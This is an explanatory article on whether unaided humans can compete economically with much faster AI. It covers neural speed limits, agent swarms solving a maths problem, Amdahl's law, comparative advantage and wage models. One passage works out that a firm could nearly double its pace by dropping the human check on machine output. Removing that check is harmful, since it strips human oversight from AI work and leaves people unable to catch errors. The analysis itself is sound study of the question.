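# Whether humans can keep up with faster machines, and what could protect them if they cannot

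## What it means for humans to compete with faster machines

Economists have long studied competition between people and machines, mostly one trade at a time, such as weavers against looms or clerks against calculating machines. Newer research is about artificial intelligence (AI) that could do nearly all mental work, think many times faster than a person, copy itself and improve within months. If such machines arrive, people may no longer be able to earn a living, build wealth or gain a say in public affairs by offering something others need. Researchers ask whether people could keep up and, if not, what might secure their position.

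Much depends on which humans are competing. An unaided human is a person whose brain has not been enhanced by implants or genetic change, and who has not become a brain emulation, a working computer copy of a particular human brain (also called an upload or "em"). Unaided humans may still use AI as a tool. A lawyer who gives a week's reading to a chatbot is unaided, because the lawyer still takes in the answer and makes a decision at the speed of ordinary nerve cells. In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) used a broader definition of enhancement, counting everyday computer use as a way of amplifying intelligence. On that view, a person with a doctorate and a good workstation was already more than human, at least on a written intelligence test.

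A protection is any arrangement meant to secure people's lives, property or influence when they cannot secure these by competing. Pensions and the law against theft already do this for the old and the weak. Such arrangements have always depended on a majority who could work, pay taxes and fight, and it is far from clear what would sustain them if nearly everyone needed them at once.

### What there is to compete for

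Paid work comes first because most people depend on it for everything else. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reports that labour has received roughly 60 per cent of US national output for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of that output. The economy is largely people producing things for other people. A machine that does a job for less therefore removes a wage, along with some of the spending that producers relied on to decide what to make.

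A person can lose a job and still keep their wealth, such as a house or shares. In *The Age of Robots*, the roboticist Moravec (1993) emphasizes that a firm can replace its workers with something more efficient, but under present law its owners stay owners until they sell.

Machines can compete with people for political influence without standing for election, because the competition is mostly indirect. States have needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and Kulveit and colleagues, following the sociologist Charles Tilly, think this need did much to make governments responsive. A government that lives on taxes from machine firms needs its citizens less. Oil states are the usual comparison, and writers draw opposite lessons from them. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing machine work, treats Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as a warning, though its statement that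 most of their citizens live in abject poverty fits Venezuela much better than the other two. Moravec had earlier pointed to Saudi Arabia and Kuwait as places where new wealth reached most citizens within a generation. Both may be partly right, since citizens can become richer without gaining political influence.

Humans and machines can also compete for land, energy and raw materials. A data centre can need the same land and electricity as a farm. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy that produces more every year while basic goods become too expensive for people, because machine firms put the same resources to more profitable use. Entertainment might be almost free in such an economy while heating is unaffordable.

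Losses in one of these contests tend to spread to the others, because money buys political influence and people with political influence decide who gets money. But people who have lost their wages and kept their votes can vote themselves an income, and several of the proposed protections depend on this.

### Speed, quality and number

Speed is only one advantage a machine might have over a person. The speed ratio is how many times faster a machine does a given piece of thinking than a person does. If a report takes a person eight hours and a machine 48 seconds, the ratio for that report is 600. A machine has no single speed ratio, because the ratio for another task may be 5, or less than one if the person is faster. The ratio also excludes time spent on anything other than thinking, such as waiting for a crop to grow.

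Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. One hour for the captors would feel like about 114 years to the prisoner, who Vinge thought would surely find a way out. He called this speed advantage "weak superhumanity", because a mind can be very fast and still be limited. He doubted that a dog's mind, sped up enough to live through a thousand years of dog life, would reach any human insight. "Strong superhumanity" would be a difference in the quality of thought, like that between a dog and its owner.

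Having more minds is different from having faster or better ones. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, illustrates this with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. According to the notes, more minds are a poor substitute for a faster one. Someone who works at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one would. Extra minds help when a job divides into parts, but even then they have to put effort into keeping each other informed.

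Digital minds could have all these advantages together. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists processing speed and exact copying as separate items, alongside larger working memory and the direct sharing of experience. Copying has the least precedent in human life. A hospital that wants a second surgeon must wait years for the training, but the owner of a trained AI can copy it along with its skills and memories. Running an AI faster and running more copies both take computing power, so an owner can to some extent choose between them. The economist Robin Hanson, in an interview on The Jim Rutt Show, made the same point about brain emulations, which would run faster for anyone willing to pay for more processors. He guessed that a typical emulation would run at about a thousand times human speed, which would give it some eighty years of experience in a calendar month.

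Each of these advantages threatens something different. A high speed ratio shuts people out of activities where timing decides the result, such as financial trading. Superior quality of thought produces decisions that people cannot check even with unlimited time. Copying does the most damage where a society allots something to each individual, such as a vote or a welfare payment. Bostrom (2004) observed in *The Future of Human Evolution* that a state that promised emulations a minimum income and let them copy themselves freely would soon be bankrupt, however quickly its economy grew. Slowing the machines down would not prevent such a bankruptcy.

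### Two ways of being outcompeted

The same essay by Bostrom gives "outcompeted" two senses. In the first, one group gradually acquires another's resources until the losers have nothing left and die out, as ordinarily happens in nature. In the second, the losers survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but their share of the population and its wealth steadily shrinks. Machines outcompete people absolutely when people lose the resources they hold until none are left, and relatively when people keep those resources but their share of the total shrinks towards zero.

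To illustrate the absolute sense, suppose the people of a town have no wages and live on savings of 1,000 units, which earn no interest. Their living costs are 40 units a year, so at steady prices the savings last 25 years. If machine firms bid up energy and land so that living costs rise by 10 per cent a year, the savings run out early in the fourteenth year, even though nobody has stolen anything.

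To illustrate the relative sense, suppose people and machine-run firms each start with 100 units of wealth, and people's wealth grows by 2 per cent a year while the firms' grows by 10 per cent. After fifty years, people have about 269 units, but their share of the total has fallen from half to roughly 2.2 per cent. After a century, they have about seven times their original wealth but own about one part in 1,900 of the total.

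People disagree about whether the second case is a misfortune. Bostrom thought it a disaster even if everyone's property stayed safe, because the winners would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have gone to better purposes. Someone who mainly wants a comfortable life might be content with the sevenfold gain. That seems reasonable for things an economy can make more of, such as medicine, but much less so for things in fixed supply. If everyone bids for land in proportion to their wealth, people with 2.2 per cent of the wealth get 2.2 per cent of the land on sale, plus whatever they already own and refuse to sell. Political influence is also relative, so everyone can't have more of it at once. Relative loss may also lead to absolute loss. Bostrom questioned whether the weaker party could, in the long run, prevent expropriation, the taking of property without consent or fair payment.

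Kulveit and colleagues make a similar distinction between relative and absolute "disempowerment" and extend it beyond wealth. Their example of relative disempowerment in culture is many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and languages have gained new tools and audiences but remain marginal in the states around them. They warn that relative disempowerment is easy to miss because output and living standards may both be rising while it happens.

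The losers in Bostrom's 2004 essay are what he calls "eudaemonic" agents, conscious beings who do some things for their own sake, such as joking, dancing or raising children. The winners are agents that give all this up for growth. Some of the winners could be emulations of human beings, so the two sides are not humans and machines.

### Labour, values and the things valued

In a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished three things that are usually found together: labour, the values that direct it, and the things valued. If a parent hires a guard to protect the children while they sleep, the guard supplies the labour and the parent's care for the children directs it. The children are what the parent values, and they do none of the work.

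In an ordinary job, one person often fills all three roles. A baker does the baking, decides what the wages are for, and spends much of the money on their own welfare. The guard example suggests that people can lose their usefulness as workers without losing the other two roles, though cases like the baker's make it natural to assume the opposite. If a machine replaces the guard, the parent's wishes still govern what happens at the door. People could in principle become useless as workers and keep their influence, provided that capable machines competed on their behalf. Carlsmith thought this picture was strange and open to many objections, but that its core was worth taking seriously.

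Relying on a guard can fail in several ways. The guard may not do as the parent asks, which AI researchers call the alignment problem. The parent may have no money for a guard, having lost a job to the same kind of machine. Or the guard may gradually change what the parent wants. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) examines this last problem using a standard theorem of economics, which holds that under certain conditions a competitive market reaches a point where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. The theorem assumes that the people whose preferences count make the choices themselves. Machines that choose for people, and shape their preferences in the process, undermine that assumption. Moravec foresaw a similar problem in 1993, when he described companies using detailed models of human psychology to steer their customers "like adults redirecting toddlers".

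The children in the example are safe and loved, but they decide nothing. People could also end up being cared for with no say in how. Kulveit and colleagues make a harsher comparison, to cattle on an industrial farm, which are fed and housed by a system they neither understand nor influence.

Carlsmith's terms also apply to Bostrom's 2004 essay, which describes a contest between values. An emulated person who dropped every interest except work would be among the winners, but people who valued the lost interests would take no comfort in that mind's human origin.

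### How the debate developed

Vinge told a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993 that competition would produce superhuman minds whatever governments did, but that people, who start the process, have "the freedom to establish initial conditions". Three months later Moravec described robots displacing nearly all human labour while people lived on as owners, voters and, in effect, pensioners. In 2004 Bostrom was less hopeful about leaving matters to the market and looked to a single world authority. Hanson argued in 2009 that people should worry less about the values of future robots than about sharing a law with them, much as someone choosing a country to retire to would care more about low prices and safe property than about the inhabitants' opinions. Most writing on the dangers of AI meanwhile dealt with sudden seizures of power. In January 2025 Kulveit and colleagues wrote instead about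 what they call gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as economies, states and culture stop needing people. Several papers in 2026 have proposed taxes on machines or legal rights for them.

Some hold that unaided humans will fall behind at almost all work. Others expect people to keep some paid work without special measures, because certain tasks will still need them or because customers will still want a human priest or poet. Supporters of augmentation, which means raising a person's own mental ability by implants, genetic selection, drugs or brain emulation, want people to change enough to keep up, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents the choice as scaling up human cognition or accepting a succession. Hanson would rely on property rights under a shared law, and *Against Coercion* (2026) would give machines legal personhood and property of their own so that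 they have reason to uphold that law. Advocates of an endowment, a stock of wealth or rights given to people before machines become dominant, want to act early, while governments still have an incentive to look after their citizens, as *Position* argues. Others would slow the machines, or reserve certain decisions and places for people, as Moravec did in proposing that radically enhanced humans should have to leave Earth. Bostrom favoured a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, because he thought only a power without rivals could safely restrain competition.

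Sceptics doubt that any of these protections would last. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a reply to the argument from shared law, raises the question of whether law is stable for reasons that would apply to any agents or only because of human traits such as empathy and conformism. Another objection is that people could remain protected without being free, because a power could still interfere in their choices whenever it liked, even if it never did.

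## The case that unaided humans will be outpaced

The argument that people will fall behind starts with the speed of nerve cells, which practice and schooling do not change. A cell in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, sends a few electrical pulses a second on average, and few cells exceed several hundred even under strong stimulation. An ordinary computer chip's clock ticks several billion times a second. The fastest nerve fibres carry a signal about 100 metres in a second, while a copper wire carries a signal the same distance in less than a millionth of a second.

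Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that as mammals evolved, brain volume grew several thousandfold while the brain's main rhythms kept nearly the same timing. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki has suggested that muscles are the reason. The proteins that make muscle contract are much the same in all mammals, so commands from the brain have to arrive within much the same intervals, whatever the brain's size. If Buzsáki is right, human thought is slow partly because the human body moves slowly.

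A nerve cell combines signals from thousands of others before it fires, and billions of such cells work at once, whereas a large AI model needs billions of arithmetic steps to produce a single word. Machine parts may therefore be many millions of times faster than nerve cells without machines being faster than people by the same ratio. The speed of the parts shows how much room machines have to get faster, but finding out who is ahead now requires measuring whole people and whole machines.

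The argument is that people think slowly and about more or less one thing at a time. Machines already write out reasoning faster than people do, and their owners can make thousands of copies and pass on to every copy what one has found. The machines also improve every few months while people stay as they are, so any lead people have at a task is likely to be temporary.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. They list the different actions a person could take in a given time, leave out variations that make no difference to the task, and calculate how much uncertainty the person's actual choice removes. In typing, only the choice of key counts, because striking a key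 harder doesn't change the text.

Typing gives the simplest calculation. A very good typist copies 120 words a minute, or 2 words a second. At 5 characters a word and 1 bit a character, that is 2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits a second. Each character counts for only 1 bit, even though a keyboard has dozens of keys, because English is so predictable that a reader can usually guess much of what comes next. Typists depend on this predictability, and their speed drops sharply when they copy random letters.

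To test whether slow fingers limit the rate, Zheng and Meister looked at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded, since they study the cube before they turn it. The cube has about 2 to the power of 65 possible arrangements, and a record holder took in the one presented in 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits a second. Contestants who memorise a shuffled pack of cards reach about 18 bits a second, and the record for memorising strings of ones and zeros works out at about 5. Professional players of the video game StarCraft reach 10. Across all the activities they collected, the rates run from about 5 to 50, with reading and object recognition near the top, so 10 is best taken as an order of magnitude.

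The eye, by contrast, takes in about 1.6 billion bits a second. Nobody has fully explained why so little of this reaches behaviour, though part of the reason must be that people follow one train of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters examine candidate moves one after another. Meister told Scientific American that the discrepancy would be smaller if people could have a thousand thoughts in parallel at 10 bits a second each.

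The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected in The New York Times (2024) that the figure leaves out the unconscious signals that keep a person upright or correct a stumble, which would raise the total enormously. The omission matters a good deal for comparisons with robots but much less for mental work, and Sauerbrei called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, written for a company that develops brain implants, Angle interprets the same experiments as showing a limit somewhere below 50 bits a second. Jiang points out that all the estimates come from people acting through a natural body, so a faster inner stream of plans or meanings could exist without showing up in behaviour. Experiments have not yet settled whether it does.

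Any such figure is also limited as proof, because bits measure how much a person decides, not how well. A judge's verdict of guilty or not guilty carries at most one bit and may rest on a month of careful thought. Zheng and Meister's conclusion that machines will excel at every human task does not follow from the only reason they give, that computing power doubles every two years. Computers passed 10 bits a second many decades ago and for most of that time could not hold a conversation. They can now do work for which quality counts, and the case that humans will be outpaced depends on that change as much as on raw speed.

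### Ten thousand copies and one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The problem, which had been open for roughly 90 years, asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit, when the motion starts out smooth. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents proved in 88 hours that the equations can break down in this way when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. An agent is an AI model that works towards a goal over many steps and can use tools, for instance to run code. Writing out and checking the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step, took another 17 hours.

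OpenAI also reported how much text the agents wrote, which allows a rough estimate of their speed. They wrote some 130 billion tokens, the text fragments that a language model produces one at a time, each about three quarters of a word. Spread over 10,000 agents and 88 hours, this is about 41 tokens, or 30 words, per agent per second. The very good typist writes two words per second, so the agents put thoughts into words about 15 times as fast. The ratio was probably higher while the agents were writing, because the average includes time they spent waiting for tools and assumes that all of them ran from start to finish. By the measure Zheng and Meister use for typing, each agent produced roughly 160 bits per second.

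A speedup of fifteen is far below the thousand that Hanson guessed for emulations and the million that Vinge imagined. Most of the project's pace came from the number of agents. One person typing 120 words a minute for eight hours every working day would need about 6,800 years to write as much as the project did.

Humanity also has billions of minds, but few can work on the equations of fluid flow, and each of those took two decades or more to train. OpenAI could assign agents as it liked. While some were still working on other prize problems, a group of nearly 100 solved a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI's staff then moved agents over from the other problems and gave them that solution. Later the staff used a coding tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and give them to the rest. When a better-trained version of the model became available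 partway through, they switched the agents to it. The director of a research institute can circulate a good idea, but every member then has to read and understand it, and the director cannot make the whole staff cleverer overnight.

These advantages have limits. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages, or about one per agent every 20 minutes, so they did most of their work separately and must have duplicated a good deal of it. This fits the point in *Superintelligence 5* that extra minds are a poor substitute for faster ones.

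Machines differ most from people in how fast they can pass on knowledge. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who absorbed information at the human limit for 100 years, without sleep, would take in about 30 billion bits, or less than 4 gigabytes. A home internet connection of 100 megabits a second can carry that in five minutes. A machine may not be able to use a file as soon as it receives it, but copying a trained model avoids this problem.

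People played a larger part in the result than the figure of 88 hours suggests. They chose the problem, gave different versions of it to different groups and decided when to concentrate the effort. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* describes a dispute over credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had spent months on his own proof, has serious questions about how OpenAI got its result so quickly. OpenAI denies having seen his work but could not rule out that anonymised data from the use of its products had helped improve its models. If it did, human mathematicians contributed more than first appeared, though the machines would still have needed only 88 hours for the rest.

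Willison estimates that the 300 billion tokens the agents used across all the problems would have cost $15 million at the public price of OpenAI's best available model. The share for Navier–Stokes would be about $6.5 million, several times the prize for solving it.

### Improvement on one side

A person's basic mental speed is no higher at 40 than at 20, and may be slightly lower. Several measurements suggest that machines are improving quickly.

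METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the length of the software tasks that AI agents can handle. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, times human experts on each task and estimates the task length at which an agent would succeed half the time. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) puts this "time horizon" at about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by the spring of 2026. It rose 1,440-fold in about four years, doubling every four or five months.

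A horizon of 12 hours means that an agent succeeds half the time on tasks that would take an expert 12 hours. People often mistake it for the time the agent takes, which may be minutes. Few employers would keep an engineer who failed half the time. Estimates of long horizons also rest on rather few examples. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, only 31 of them would take an expert eight hours or more.

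Machines may also now be speeding up their own improvement. METR's staff worked with access to internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

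Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on an index combining many tests of ability had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR was confident that growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

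Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. So the assessment is good evidence that machines are speeding up AI research at one leading company, but weaker evidence of how much.

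How much AI speeds up AI research matters a great deal if the gains compound. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a "naive" extrapolation would then lead to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation assumes that each gain in speed produces another of similar size, but there is a well-known reason to expect the gains to shrink.

### Slow steps set the pace

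Suppose that thinking takes up 90 per cent of the time in some piece of work, and that the rest goes on things a faster mind cannot hurry, such as running an experiment or waiting for a delivery. Let p be the share that is thinking and k the speed ratio. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, the thinking now takes p/k and the remainder still takes 1 − p. So

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k).

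By Amdahl's law, if a fraction p of a job is done k times faster, the whole job goes 1/((1 − p) + p/k) times faster. If p = 0.9, a mind 100 times faster than a person's finishes the job only about 9 times faster, since 1/(0.1 + 0.009) is about 9. Raising k to a million helps very little, because the speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − p), which is 10 here.

| Share of the work that is thinking (p) | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 | Upper limit |
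|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

Once machines are fast, the share of a job that is thinking matters far more than any further increase in their speed. That share is hard to estimate for real occupations. The research group Epoch AI has made a start for AI research by dividing the work into more than sixty tasks and rating from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each one, but the ratings are its own judgements.

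In May 2026, the programmer Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust. The original had 535,496 lines. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that up to 64 copies of Claude finished the job in 11 days, for about $165,000 at public prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year. Anthropic, which makes Claude, owns Bun and employs Sumner, which may have influenced his estimate, though the program and its history are public.

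Sumner's hourly log shows that the copies added about 800,000 lines on the first full day, but "absolutely none of it worked yet", he writes. They spent most of the next ten days on some 16,000 errors that stopped the new program from running at all, and then on a very large set of tests across six kinds of computer. If the first day's writing had taken no time, the project would still have lasted ten days instead of eleven. At times a single slow search command froze the disk for minutes while every copy waited. If all 64 copies ran throughout the project, each wrote about 11 tokens a second, compared with 41 for OpenAI's agents. The jobs and models differ too much for a strict comparison, but waiting for machinery probably accounts for part of the gap.

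Even with the slow steps included, the work took 11 days instead of a year, which is 33 times faster. Those who argue that humans will be outpaced can fairly say that the formula limits how far ahead machines get, but people still fall behind. A firm that works nine times faster than its rivals finishes a year's project in under six weeks. Few competitors would survive that for long, even though the advantage is 9 and not 100.

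The slow share can also shrink, because machines can simulate some experiments and run others side by side, and better judgement may reduce the number a project needs. Surroundings built for human speed can change too. Zheng and Meister observe that engineers designed roads and junctions for drivers who handle 10 bits a second, and they expect these to be rebuilt for faster machines once the last human driver has retired. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year.

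A typical adult reads about four words a second, so it would take seven or eight people to keep up with what one of OpenAI's agents writes. Suppose that half of the slow tenth in the example above is a person checking the machine's work. Dropping the check lowers the formula's denominator from 0.109 to 0.059 and raises the speed-up from about 9 times to about 17 times. A firm under pressure from faster rivals could therefore nearly double its pace by removing the only step that involved a person.

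### Research that nobody can grade quickly

Machines still did some kinds of thinking badly in 2026, and for those the speed ratio hardly matters. The formula so far doesn't account for this, because it treats thinking as a single activity that machines do faster.

Many tests over the past year have found that AI agents can make progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* offers early evidence, from two case studies, that open-ended research is still beyond them. In each study, agents were given the central question of an unpublished research paper, six days, and computing power worth thousands of dollars. They did all the engineering without help, but the paper's authors, who judged the outcome, rejected the result in both cases.

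The Navier–Stokes proof shows that machines can have ideas as well as carry them out, since nobody had managed to find such an argument in 90 years. How well machines do at a task may depend more on how easily ideas can be tested than on whether the task needs new ones. A mathematician or an agent can test a step of a proof almost at once, and Lean can check whether the whole proof is correct. Researchers can judge a new training method only after an expensive experiment, so they have to choose well among many ideas before trying any. A field can take years to agree on whether a question was worth asking.

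The evidence for machine speed comes from a proof, a translated program with a huge set of tests, timed software tasks and benchmark scores, all of which a computer can mark. Only two research papers provide the evidence for lasting human strengths, and their results may not hold for long with the time horizon doubling every few months. None of this evidence covers running a company, negotiating a treaty or looking after a patient, so using it to predict whether machines will outpace people at those activities is guesswork. Whether people would still be paid for them also depends on more than speed.

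### Institutions as the slowest step

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the argument about slow laboratory steps to society as a whole. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the economy over decades because people and organisations had to change how they worked before they could benefit fully. They expect AI to spread gradually too, even if its abilities grow quickly, and doubt that a sudden leap to superintelligence will cut the process short.

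This is plausible for much of the economy. A machine might design a drug in an afternoon, but doctors would still have to test it on patients, a regulator would have to approve it, and hospitals would have to learn to use it. If such steps make up half the time between an idea and its use, the table shows that the whole process can become at most twice as fast, however fast the machine is.

No reform can shorten the part of a drug trial spent waiting for bodies to respond. But other delays come from rules, budgets and habits, which people can change and come under pressure to change when someone else is moving faster. Organisations that machines run from the start may have few habits to overcome. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger in medicine, law and construction, where permission and physical work take up much of the time, than in software, mathematics and finance, where a machine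 can often deliver a finished product without anyone's approval.

Slow institutions also don't make unaided people faster. They give people time, but only for as long as the institutions last. If a hospital requires a doctor's signature on every treatment, doctors keep a role there while the rule is in force, but a clinic across the border without this rule can treat its patients sooner.

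## The case that people will keep a paid role without special protection

A person can be slower than a machine at every task and still have a job. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) argues from the principle of comparative advantage that employers may go on hiring people as long as machines are more valuable in other work. Some economists point to bottlenecks, which are tasks an economy cannot do without. If only people can do these tasks, they can charge more for them as everything else gets cheaper. A third argument is that customers will value some work because a person does it, even if a machine could do it better.

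### What a slower worker can earn

In an example Smith borrows from an economics textbook, a venture capitalist types faster than any secretary but hires one anyway, because every hour of typing would take an hour away from making deals. Smith accepts that AI may one day do everything better than people, but still thinks it possible, "perhaps even likely", that the vast majority of people will have well-paid jobs.

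Suppose a machine can make either 100 units of product A or 50 units of product B in an hour, and a person can make one unit of either. The machine's owner gives up two units of A for each unit of B the machine makes, while the person gives up only one. So the person should make B and trade it for A. If they trade 1.5 units of A for each unit of B, the person gets 1.5 units of A for an hour's work instead of 1, and the owner gives 1.5 units of A for a unit of B instead of 2. Both gain, even though the machine is far better at both jobs.

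The same numbers also limit the wage. If an hour of machine time costs $1, the machine makes a unit of A for 1 cent and a unit of B for 2 cents. Nobody will pay a person more than 2 cents for a unit of B, and the person makes only one an hour. So

highest hourly wage = price of a machine hour × machine hours needed to match one hour of the person's work,

which here is $1 × 1/50, or 2 cents.

In this economy, two cents buys two units of A, twice what the person could make alone. Anyone who could live on their own produce before the machines came can live at least as well by trading with them. The wage falls below the cost of living when people also need something that machines do not make cheaper. Suppose the person needs a plot of land, and machine firms that can earn more from it bid the rent up to 3 cents for every hour the person works. The person then cannot afford to live there, and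 cannot return to self-sufficiency without land. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* argues that comparative advantage guarantees human labour some value but cannot be used to predict wages or the number of jobs.

A shortage of machines can prevent this outcome. The price of a machine hour depends on what buyers will pay, which may be far more than the machine costs to run. If machines are scarce and another hour of their time is worth $1,000 to somebody, the wage limit in the example rises from 2 cents to $20. In a 2026 repost of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith imagines an amount of computing power that could produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200. The AI works in engineering because no patient will outbid the engineering firm, so the human doctor sees the patient,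 even though the AI would produce five times as much value as a doctor.

Some of Smith's readers objected that computing power will become too cheap for this to matter. Smith replied that a society with more AI is richer and wants more from it, so the value of AI's alternative uses rises without limit. That does not follow, because wages depend on the value of one more hour of machine time. If firms can keep adding capacity at a steady cost, they will add it until an extra hour is worth only that cost, however rich everyone has become. Steve Newman objected in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* that the principle relies on simplifying assumptions that fail when conditions are very different from those it was made for. One of those assumptions is surely that the better worker is in short supply, which is true of the venture capitalist but not of an AI that a firm can copy.

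One reason to expect computing power to stay scarce, Smith writes, is that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. But Smith concedes that if energy were the only limit on computing power, the owners of that computing power might bid up energy prices until people could not afford fuel or even food. The repost therefore presents the argument as a reason for laws that stop data centres from taking too much land and energy. On that reading, comparative advantage supports good wages only if such laws are in place, and Smith's essay is a weaker case for leaving matters to the market than its title suggests.

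### Two models of growth

Bottlenecks could keep wages high even when machines are plentiful. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) examines this possibility with a mathematical model of an economy approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can perform every task humans can. Korinek and Suh assume that all work consists of small tasks that differ in how much computation they require. People can do all of these tasks, and machines can do increasingly complex ones as technology improves. They also assume that the tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so a surplus of one does not make up for a shortage of another.

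Early automation raises wages in this model, because cheap machine output makes the remaining human part more valuable. Eventually there are more people than the human-only tasks can absorb. Some have to take work that machines can also do, and everyone's wage falls to what an equivalent machine earns. If K is the amount of work machines can do and L the amount people can do, this happens when the automated share of tasks reaches

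K / (K + L).

If machine capacity is ten times human capacity, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91 per cent. In one of Korinek and Suh's illustrations with these quantities, wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, then fall by about 85 per cent as machines become able to do roughly another tenth of all tasks.

Firms can postpone the fall in wages by building more machines, because the extra machine output makes people relatively scarce again. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. With the values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, wages grow by 2 per cent a year if machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining human-only tasks each year. Wage growth peaks at 18 per cent when machines take over 9 per cent of those tasks a year, and drops to 6 per cent when they take over 15 per cent. If they take over more than 18 per cent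 a year, wages collapse. These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

All of this assumes that some harder task always remains for people. If human abilities have an upper limit, as the finite size of the brain suggests, machines reach it and wages collapse no matter how much people invest. In a scenario where full automation takes 20 years, wages rise a little and then collapse before the 20 years are up, while output grows by 18 per cent a year afterwards. In another, a burst of automation lowers wages quickly, but many difficult tasks remain and wages recover from about the ninth year. Land or minerals in fixed supply make the outlook for wages worse. When these account for a tenth of output, wages peak after about ten years and labour stops being scarce after 25 years, even though some tasks can still be done only by people.

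The economist Pascual Restrepo's *We Won’t be Missed* (2025) considers an economy in which the bottleneck argument would fail, because machines can do any work given enough computing power, and computing power grows without limit. Restrepo divides work into bottleneck tasks, such as producing energy and food, and supplementary tasks, such as crafts or hospitality, which need not expand for the economy to grow. Firms would eventually put computing power into every bottleneck task, even if people had specialised in some of them, as comparative advantage seems to recommend. The machines' output would keep growing while the people's stayed fixed, until the shortage of what people produced became too costly. Only supplementary work might be left entirely to people.

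Restrepo's wage formula generalises the 2-cent limit: a worker earns at most the value of the computing power needed to replace them. That value eventually levels off, contrary to Smith's claim that it must rise for ever. Output keeps growing, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10 to the power of 16 and 10 to the power of 18 operations a second, and that the world's computing power could one day reach 10 to the power of 54. Even at the higher figure for the brain, eight billion people would supply less than one part in a hundred trillion trillion of the total. His figure for today's computers, 10 to the power of 21, equals only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. By that measure machine capacity is still very scarce, though a machine may need much less computing power than a brain to do a particular job.

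Restrepo nevertheless concludes that average wages end up higher than before AGI, because a group of workers could otherwise set up a zone without AI, produce as they used to and earn their old wages. As with the person who trades B for A, the argument fails if the zone needs land or energy that machine firms also want. Restrepo considers this a limited danger, partly because AI would help expand the supply of both. Restrepo also argues that people own land and would collect the higher rents, but this would do little for tenants, who would have to pay them.

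Much of the apparent disagreement between the models over whether wages collapse or rise comes from their different starting points. Restrepo compares wages under AGI with those in an economy that has no computing power. Korinek and Suh compare them with wages in an economy where machines already do much of the work and people earn a premium for the rest. In their model, if technology does not otherwise improve, the wage after full automation exactly equals the wage before any automation. With their starting values, that is about 36 per cent of what workers earn when the simulation begins. Both models also allow for machines that speed up research, which would raise the wage again, though labour's share of income still shrinks to nothing in Restrepo's model.

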